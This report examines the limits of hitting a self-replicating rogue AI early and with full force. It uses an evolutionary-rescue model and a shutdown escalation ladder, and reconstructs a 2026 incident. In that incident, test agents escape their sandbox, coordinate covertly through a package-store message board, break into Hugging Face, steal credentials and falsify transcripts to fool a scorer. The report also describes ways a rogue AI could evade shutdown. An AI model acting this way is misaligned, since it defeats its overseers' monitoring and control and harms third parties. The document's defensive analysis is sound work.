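# The limits on hitting a self-replicating rogue AI early and with full force

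## Why would defenders want to strike a replicating AI early and hard?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, whatever the cause. The systems discussed here are mostly AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser so that they can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. An agent is a set of files, the largest of which hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies those files to a suitable computer and starts them there has a second agent. Replication means that an AI system does this itself, especially on computers its developer does not control.

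Graduated escalation starts with mild countermeasures, such as closer monitoring or cancelling a stolen password, and moves to stronger ones only as the milder ones fail. Overwhelming early escalation means using the strongest available countermeasures at the first credible sign of a replicating rogue AI, for example by taking whole data centres offline while there are still few copies. Defenders might prefer to escalate early because copies multiply and may also adapt, so full force should work best and cause the least disruption at the start.

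### Breaking in, breaking out and running loose

News reports have used the word "rogue" for different events. An AI system can break into someone else's computers, break out of its developer's test environment, or run copies of itself where its developer cannot switch them off. The difference matters because a system that has broken into other computers may still be running entirely on its developer's servers, where that one company can stop it. Once copies run beyond the developer's reach, the company can no longer stop the system alone, and the argument about multiplying copies applies in full only in this case.

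In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Alan Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, denied that this was "really running amok". In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its own scale of loss-of-control risk. Scientific American also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents built on both companies' models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge.

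At the end of October 2026, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) summarized the signs so far that AI could replicate beyond a developer's reach. Agents in testing may be able to get round monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts that their operators did not know about. The white paper lists copies on outside infrastructure as a way a shutdown could fail, but it cites no case of this happening. It also says that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, so the ability may be closer than the lack of cases suggests.

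There is also laboratory evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication strictly, as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself (weights, application code and the software to run them) on other machines or clusters without human supervision. The experiments tested for something milder. The researchers put agents built on 21 models in charge of a service on a managed cluster of servers, and in one task they gave the agents a surge of user requests. An agent could add copies of its own service with an ordinary administrator's command, and the researchers counted how often it made more than the job needed. Over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency to make too many copies.

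The ability to replicate did not always come with a tendency to replicate too much. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials of the traffic task, but Qwen made too many copies every time and Claude never did. The models tested were mostly from 2025 or earlier, and they were scaling up inside a cluster they had permission to manage, which is very different from installing themselves on a stranger's machine.

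### The argument from evolutionary rescue

The most precise version of the argument for early force comes from biology. Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population is heading for extinction because its environment has turned hostile, but a resistant variant arises and spreads in time to save it. Conservationists hope for this, but defenders facing a replicating AI would want to prevent it, as doctors do when they treat an infection.

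Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, work with a stripped-down case. The environment changes suddenly and then stays as it is. Ordinary individuals no longer replace themselves, and their number shrinks by a fraction r each generation. A change in a single gene confers resistance. Resistant individuals are absent or rare at the start, and their number tends to grow by a fraction g each generation. The chance that a new mutant rescues the population is then approximately

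P(rescue) = 1 − exp(−2Nug/r)

where N is the size of the population when the change hits and u is the rate at which resistant mutants arise.

A population that starts at N and shrinks by a fraction r each generation totals N/r individuals over all its generations, and these produce about Nu/r resistant mutants. Most of the mutants' lines die out by chance while they still have only one or two members, and each mutant has about a 2g chance of founding a lasting line. The expected number of lasting resistant lines is therefore 2Nug/r. The chance of getting none is exp(−2Nug/r), so the chance of rescue is 1 − exp(−2Nug/r).

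Suppose that one new individual in 10,000 is resistant (u = 0.0001), and that each generation the resistant individuals increase by 10% while the susceptible ones decrease by 10% (g = r = 0.1). A population of 1,000 will then produce an average of 0.2 lasting resistant lines, which makes the chance of rescue about 18%. A population of 100,000 will produce an average of 20, which makes rescue nearly certain. If r is instead 0.5, so that half of the susceptible individuals disappear each generation, the chance of rescue for the population of 1,000 falls to about 4%.

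In these terms, striking early means a small N and striking hard means a large r. They are poor substitutes for each other. N grows from 1,000 to 100,000 in fewer than seven doublings, and at 100,000 the fivefold harsher treatment only lowers the chance of rescue to 98%, so in this model extra force helps a late defender very little.

The 4% figure depends on holding g at 0.1, which assumes that harsher treatment does not slow the resistant line at all. If the line is only partially resistant, more force slows it too, and beyond some point it cannot grow. Chevin and Bridle's (2025) review, *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, reports that new mutations can rescue a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress. That range is narrower still if fewer mutations help under harsher conditions, in which case u falls as r rises. Partial resistance and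 a falling u both favour hitting hard.

Force still helps, but much less, when some individuals are already resistant at the start. *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) gives a fuller form of the same approximation that counts these individuals alongside the new mutants. With k of them, the chance of rescue becomes 1 − exp(−2g(k + Nu/r)). If the population of 1,000 includes just one, the chance is 33% under the gentler treatment and 21% under the harsher one, up from 18% and 4% with none.

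Tanaka and Wahl also found that when the resistant trait is slightly harmful in normal times, extinction can be most likely for a medium-sized population, because a very small one sometimes happens to consist mostly of resistant individuals already. A defender could have similar bad luck by catching an AI when it has only a few copies, all on machines that nobody can reach.

### Sudden and gradual pressure

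Orr and Unckless model one sudden blow. Graduated escalation raises the pressure in steps, and experiments on bacteria have tested the effect of doing so. In a study published in *Nature* in 2013, Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew hundreds of populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in tiny wells and raised the dose of an antibiotic at a gradual, moderate or rapid rate. Biologists already knew that gradual change makes survival more likely, because more individuals stay alive and so have more chances to mutate. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes another reason the team found.

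The researchers looked at known resistance genes in the survivors of the gradual and moderate treatments and found several mutations together. They then engineered bacteria to test each mutation on its own. Some mutations protected the bacteria only at low doses, but they opened the way to further mutations, and bacteria with both could survive the full dose. Populations that met the high dose abruptly could not take this two-step path and could survive only through a single mutation that worked straight away.

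In a separate experiment, reported in *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity*, abrupt antibiotic treatment wiped out more bacterial populations than milder treatment, though most still survived it. Researchers exposed bacteria to rising doses of cefotaxime, up to four times the concentration that normally stops growth. The steepest schedule, which reached the growth-stopping concentration immediately, wiped out 8 of 25 populations, while all 19 populations on milder schedules survived.

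In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) treated hundreds of populations of the bacterium with different doses of streptomycin. Initial population size and genetic diversity both affected survival, as theory predicts, and the populations that shrank least at first were the most likely to recover.

A mild countermeasure against a replicating AI would be like the low dose. Cancelling one stolen password stops the copies that relied on it alone but leaves copies with a spare running. If the survivors then learn to keep several spares, they are more likely to survive when defenders start cancelling accounts in bulk. A first strike on every account at once would not have given them the chance to learn this.

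### How far the analogy holds

Most of the differences between AI copies and bacteria make the defenders' position worse. A resistant bacterium has to grow its own line from one individual, whereas an AI copy that finds a way round a countermeasure could share that method with all the other copies. In the formula, 2g (the chance that a lone mutant founds a lasting line) would rise to about 1. For the population of 1,000, that change alone raises the chance of rescue from 18% to 63%, and under the harsher treatment from 4% to 18%.

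An AI can work on a solution rather than wait for a lucky accident, so u is no longer a small constant, and its value can't be estimated from the bacterial experiments. The AI can also prepare before anyone attacks by placing a few copies where it expects the defenders to have no reach. These copies are the k individuals in the fuller formula, against which extra force does least. Foresight therefore strengthens the case for acting early more than the case for acting hard.

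Unlike a population of bacteria, which is gone when the last cell dies, an AI can survive with no copies running, because its weights can sit idle on a disk indefinitely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a system that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when emergency measures are being relaxed. The scheme would be slow and need long preparation, but it illustrates why Gruetzemacher treats containing the threat and removing it as separate jobs. If defenders lift the measures after only containing the AI, it can start up again.

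A falling count of copies is also poor evidence of success. When a resistant line saves a population, total numbers follow a U-shaped curve, falling at first while that line is still too small to notice. Orr and Unckless found that, among populations that recover, those that decline faster rebound later. If something similar holds for AI copies, a harder strike would make survival less likely, but if it failed, the quiet period before the rebound would be longer.

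Some differences between AI copies and bacteria favor defenders. Copies of one model start out nearly identical, and Ramsayer and colleagues' result on genetic diversity suggests that this is a weakness, since a countermeasure that works on one copy may work on all of them. A capable model also needs powerful hardware, which a bacterium does not. However, removing the vulnerable copies can help the resistant ones. Chevin and Bridle describe how the decline of ordinary individuals reduces competition and can let a rare resistant variant grow faster. Resistant AI copies might benefit in the same way if they share a limited pool of hijacked machines with the others.

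So the numbers from the comparison do not transfer, but it still seems true that few copies are easier to remove than many, that unprepared copies are easier to remove than prepared ones, and that increasing pressure slowly gives an opponent more time to adapt.

### The self-exfiltration window

Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion without the biology, sorting hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A highly capable but hardly embedded system is in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window (exfiltration is the security term for smuggling data out). The system has just begun to operate independently, has no backup infrastructure or distributed presence, and still depends on computers and networks that somebody can identify. This window is short. The opposite case is a swarm of modestly capable agents that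 is hard to eradicate because the agents are spread over cloud services and consumer devices and keep copying themselves.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players were too slow to stop a rogue AI. The AI went rogue conspicuously, and the players unplugged all the servers internationally, but locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. An exercise like this mainly reflects what its players believe about AI, so it illustrates the worry but isn't much of a test of it.

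For hostile systems, Gruetzemacher recommends a graduated series of steps rather than full force at the start. The steps are modelled on nuclear strategy, with increasingly senior people authorising each one. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that people arrange beforehand and can quickly reset. Shutting down critical infrastructure comes last, because it would probably harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. It also requires extremely confident verification, which Gruetzemacher admits may not come quickly. Force would work best during the early window, when defenders are also likely to know least.

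### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses, from monitoring up to cutting electrical power. Colgan and colleagues describe one with six rungs, and for each rung they say who would have to act and why the action might fail.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI conceals what it is doing, or no person is watching closely enough |
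| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
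| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

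Cutting power is the last rung on the ladder because it is the least precise and most damaging response. Graduated escalation would start at the bottom and move up, while overwhelming early escalation would skip the lower rungs, or use several at once, and immediately target whole facilities, networks or power supplies.

The ladder also helps explain the hurry, because rungs can fail while defenders are still working through them. Shutting down the model is enough only until a copy runs somewhere else, and shutting down a facility only until there is a second one. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could make several rungs fail together by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. They add that even the top rung, pulling the plug, is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish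 itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### What early force requires

Defenders can't use any of this force until someone able to respond notices the rogue activity. The time between the start of that activity and its discovery is the detection lag. Next comes attribution, which means establishing whether an AI is behind the attack, whose it is, whether anyone is directing it, and where it is running. Defenders can act before attribution only by taking a no-regret action, a response worth taking whoever or whatever is responsible.

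Defenders also have to be sure enough that the threat is real, because some alarms will be false positives, with no rogue AI present. Each response has an action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which the response is justified. Somebody must have the authority to order the response and the practical means to carry it out. The strongest measures are broad cutoffs, which disconnect or switch off computing, networks or power that many uninvolved people share. People have to be able to bear the resulting collateral damage, which is the harm to those uninvolved people.

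All of this takes time, during which the copies can keep multiplying. If they doubled once a day and a defender took a week to get from the first sign to the first strike, 1,000 copies would become 128,000. In the worked example, rescue was already close to certain at 100,000.

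## How long does a rogue AI go unnoticed?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides real dates for several of these delays. People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company realised that its own agents had broken into someone else's computers. Most of the delay came after those first signs, while different people saw different parts of the problem without recognising what it was.

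OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. All of them could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, because they needed it to install ordinary tools.

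### Early signs, May to early July

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On May 8 an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not open. It tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, the package store, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12 another agent with a missing file left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own. Agents that were not supposed to be in contact gradually came to use the package store as a message board.

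By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report mentions no response. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training the persistent research model on June 11, and that model could read the messages that earlier models had left.

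On June 26 agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but agents taking a hacking test would probably scan a network, so the staff may have thought the test had only gone slightly off course.

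The agents continued until late on July 4, when the volume of their traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The outage set off another alert, and on July 5 responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. The detection and response leaders still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the June responders had described it eight days before.

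Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. That afternoon they started a new message board.

The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, objects that OpenAI patched the server but kept training the models that had used the first board. OpenAI's later review gives this some support, finding that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training then reinforced the habit. Deleting the messages therefore did not remove what the model had learned. Like a low antibiotic dose that leaves bacteria alive and more resistant, the limited countermeasure closed one route but left agents with some practice at finding such routes, and they found another. Suspending the research model on July 5 would probably have prevented the attack, because that model drove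 most of the activity and ran only where OpenAI could switch it off.

### The attack, and who noticed it

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and some guessed that Hugging Face might host useful material. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, agents extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters.

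Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort real warnings from the daily noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. On July 13 the company locked out the agents that were still active. The weekend may have delayed its response. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

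Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which delayed the investigation. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

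When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its part in the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI learned of the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

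A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, independently of Hugging Face, after detecting unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

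OpenAI's monitoring therefore missed the attack on Hugging Face but caught something that agents did six days after it ended, and responders worked backwards from there. If the agents had stayed quiet after July 13, OpenAI might not have learned of its role unless Hugging Face had traced the attack back to it.

### How matching credentials joined the two investigations

The agents had been keeping stolen data and tools in a user's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders preserved the files from that account and on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

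A credential of this kind is a long string of characters that nobody would produce by chance, so the two companies were clearly looking at the same stolen credentials. The match alone made a common culprit likely but not certain, since two separate thieves could have taken them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

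OpenAI could make the connection within about a day of its alert because both companies had kept their evidence and were willing to compare it. Attribution can go wrong in many ways that did not arise here.

### Shutting the models down

In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and sharply reduced the research environment's access to the outside world.

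Stopping the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the research model and models derived from it. One more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, was still in light use until staff found it and shut it down on July 29.

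OpenAI had trained the models, controlled the computers they ran on, and by then had the whole company working on the problem. It still took nine days to find the last version after learning what its agents had done. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders find and halt test runs across the whole company by type of agent or task.

### The separate delays

| Delay | Start | End | Length |
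|---|---|---|---|
| To the first sighting | First note between agents, May 12 | A team sees the board and disallowed internet access, about May 26 | About 14 days |
| From sighting to security alert | About May 26 | Alert about network scanning, June 27 | About 32 days |
| To recognition at OpenAI | Agents regain internet access, July 8 | Alert that starts the main response, July 19 | 11.5 days |
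| To recognition at Hugging Face | First confidential data taken, July 11 | Agents locked out, July 13 | About 2 days |
| To linking the two investigations | Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Credentials match, July 20 | 4 days |
| To stopping the test runs | OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| To stopping the research model | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Training and inference stop, July 25 | 6 days |
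| To full shutdown | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Last checkpoint shut down, July 29 | 10 days |

The detection lag here is 11.5 days if the July escape counts as a new event, or 69 days if it is counted from the note of May 12 to July 20, when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Before OpenAI published the earlier history, The Decoder reported a gap of at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and that realisation.

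One can reasonably object to the longer figure, because the first notes were odd rather than dangerous and the agents wrote them with credentials that OpenAI had given them. Disallowed internet access is a better candidate for the start of rogue activity, which makes the delay 54 days, from May 26 to the July 19 alert. During that time, a team saw the access, and responders looked into the June alert and let the run continue. Better sensors would have done little to shorten this part of the delay, because the people who noticed needed a rule for what to do next, or at least somebody to tell.

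OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and their actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. With this rule, OpenAI has settled in advance part of the trade-off between waiting and acting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, which would have cut the 11.5 days to fewer than three. But OpenAI already knew the details of that case when it made the estimate, so the monitors could do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen before.

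### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the second message board. Between July 8 and July 13, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

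The behaviour spread quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. The share then rose to over 90%. OpenAI had started all of these agents itself, so this was not replication, but it supports the idea that one copy's discovery can quickly become available to all the others.

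Wijk and colleagues also found that the attack had mostly died down before anyone responded. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think some external process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out only the remaining agents, so the table makes its two-day response look a little more decisive than it was.

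The investigators describe in detail how limited their investigation was. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI defined the period, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions from an earlier post by the investigators, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they marked. They could not run the research model and had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that OpenAI supplied. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators say that these agents made errors and that they could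 not rule out deception.

Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Even so, investigators can no longer assume that an agent's own records are complete and true.

The investigators did not examine the events of May, anything after July 13, or how well OpenAI responded. Most dates in the table therefore rest on OpenAI's account, although the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the middle dates.

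### How long human intruders stay hidden

Security companies have long measured a similar delay for human intruders. They call it dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone discovers it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median was 14 days in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, up from 11 the year before. In 52% of cases, the victim found the first evidence itself.

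By that standard OpenAI's 11.5 days was ordinary and Hugging Face's two days was fast. But the median covers very different kinds of intruders. Some criminals reveal themselves deliberately, for example to demand a ransom, whereas spies try to stay. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may be unable to tell how it got in or how far it went.

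The IT workers may be the closest human parallel to the agents at OpenAI. Both used access they had been given, so little about their presence was suspicious. A rogue AI that had copied itself elsewhere and was trying to survive would be more like the spies. All these figures leave out intruders nobody has found, so the true averages are longer.

Human intruders also spread quickly once they are in. "Breakout time" is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, one criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

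The agents at Hugging Face stood out for their number. Hundreds of them tried different approaches at once and shared what worked. They were not obviously faster, though. They ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07 on July 11, and the first confirmation from several other servers came nearly two hours later. A defender may therefore need days to find an intruder that can spread in minutes or hours, and this was already true before AI agents were involved.

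### What the delay does to the number of copies

If each copy of a rogue AI sets up new copies at a steady rate, the population grows exponentially. After a time t it is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start and d is the doubling time, in the same units as t. After one doubling time the population is twice as large, after two it is four times as large, and so on.

The next table starts from a single copy and applies the delays above. The doubling times are illustrative, because nobody has measured one for an AI outside its developer's control.

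| Time unnoticed | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (Hugging Face) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 days (OpenAI, July 8 to 19, rounded down) | 3 | 45 | 2,048 |
| 14 days (median for human intruders) | 4 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 122 days (median for espionage) | About 176,000 | More than the world's computers could run | More than the world's computers could run |

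An 11-day delay could mean a handful of copies or a couple of thousand, depending on how fast they multiply. The number of starting copies matters much less. Starting with ten copies instead of one multiplies every figure by ten, which has the same effect as a little over three more days' delay if the copies double daily.

Faster detection helps most when the population grows fastest. If the number of copies doubles daily, cutting the delay from 11 days to five and a half reduces it from 2,048 to 45, but if it doubles weekly, the same cut only reduces it from three to about two. If OpenAI's current monitors really would have caught the July escape in under three days, a population that doubled daily would have reached eight copies at most.

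The formula does not hold for numbers as large as those in the bottom row. Copies would run short of suitable machines to hire or hijack long before reaching them. Growth would then slow, and d would no longer be constant.

Fast growth is also easier to notice. The agents at OpenAI prompted the July 5 investigation by overloading a server, and copies that doubled every day would need twice as many machines each day, which would probably show up in somebody's bills or performance figures. The right-hand column is therefore most plausible for short delays. An AI that grew slowly might be the more serious problem. If it doubled only once a week but stayed hidden as long as a typical spy, it would pass 100,000 copies in under 17 weeks. In the worked example from evolutionary rescue, a population of that size was nearly certain to survive even much harsher treatment.

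### Copies on other people's computers

The Hugging Face case cannot be used to estimate how long it would take to find copies like these, because the models stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. The agents ran commands on computers belonging to Hugging Face and others, but OpenAI could still read their transcripts, trace them to a particular test and switch them off. If copies were scattered across hijacked machines and rented accounts, no single organisation would have all the logs, and most of the machines' owners would not know what to look for. OpenAI's new monitors would be of little use, because they read the reasoning only of agents that OpenAI runs itself. Scattered copies could therefore stay hidden for much longer than 11 days, though nobody has a real case from which to estimate how much longer.

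*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 post by METR, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale once they could earn or steal the money for computing. METR also expected the authorities to have difficulty shutting down copies that ran in many small, hidden clusters. The argument was about future models, and newer evidence on what models can do is now available.

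Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes tests by Palisade Research in which agents broke into vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them and started working replicas that could continue the attack. This is much closer to real replication than adding copies of a service on a cluster the agent already manages. But the targets were test machines with known weaknesses, and experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own.

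Most forecasts of when AIs would start replicating themselves outside a laboratory are scenarios. In *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on a well-known AI scenario, self-replicating AIs appear and spread from the middle of 2026. No public case had turned up by the end of October, when Colgan and colleagues listed the signs so far. That is mildly reassuring, but there would also be no public case if the AIs were good at hiding.

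In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside those companies, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against an active attempt to shut them down. The events of July fit this judgement fairly well, since the agents were active for weeks but OpenAI began stopping the test runs within hours of the July 19 alert. Newer models may be harder to remove, and even for the models METR examined, the judgement about robustness applies only once somebody is actively trying to shut the agents down.

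## How can defenders tell who or what is responsible?

Attribution involves four separate questions, and answering one often does not answer the others. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, to spy on roughly thirty targets. The model was American, but the people directing it were probably Chinese. In the attack on Hugging Face, the model belonged to OpenAI and nobody had ordered the attack.

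| Question | Responses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| Is an AI acting? | Searching for running copies and stored weights |
| Whose model is it? | Having the developer or provider revoke access or stop the model |
| Is anyone directing it? | Retaliation, sanctions, prosecution |
| Which machines does it run on? | Seizing computers, isolating a data centre, cutting its power |

The threat of retaliation can deter an attack only if someone is directing it and can call it off. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI cyberattacks by states. It separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and treats a finding on one as no proof of another. Forensic evidence such as code fingerprints can show whose system acted, but a government that wants to retaliate needs to know who gave the order.

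### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency showed how much the answers matter. The research organisation RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players, a mix of serving and former US officials and analysts, took the part of the senior committee that advises the President on national security.

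In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks came in from around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

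The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response and steps to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. They thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop a rogue AI from spreading. They considered these options mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

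If the United States mistakenly blamed China for something an AI had done and mobilised against it, it would antagonise a government whose help it badly needed. If it mistook a Chinese attack for an AI's and cooperated with China, it would give the attacker time and perhaps details of American defences. The players were also inclined to act more aggressively when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, so they might feel the most pressure to retaliate before they knew who was responsible.

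The choice may be a little less stark than it looked to the players, because the two responses exclude each other only when carried out on a large scale. A government can put its forces on alert and still call Beijing, and the players themselves wanted a back channel to China set up in advance.

Players also looked for no-regret actions, and they named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
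- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- drawing up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

Of these measures, only isolating data centres would directly cut off copies that were already running. Better defences would keep the AI off some new machines, and a plan for dealing with robots has no effect until somebody carries it out. Isolating a data centre is "no-regret" only in the sense that the case for it doesn't depend on who or what is responsible. If the data centre turns out to be clean, its customers will have lost service unnecessarily.

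The exercises are decent evidence of what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but weak evidence of how it would unfold. The players never had to work out who was responsible, because the script left out the answer in the first turn and gave it in the second. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control and made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. All the players were on the American side, so the exercises didn't test whether China would cooperate. Smith and colleagues call the report "an initial view".

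### Planted evidence

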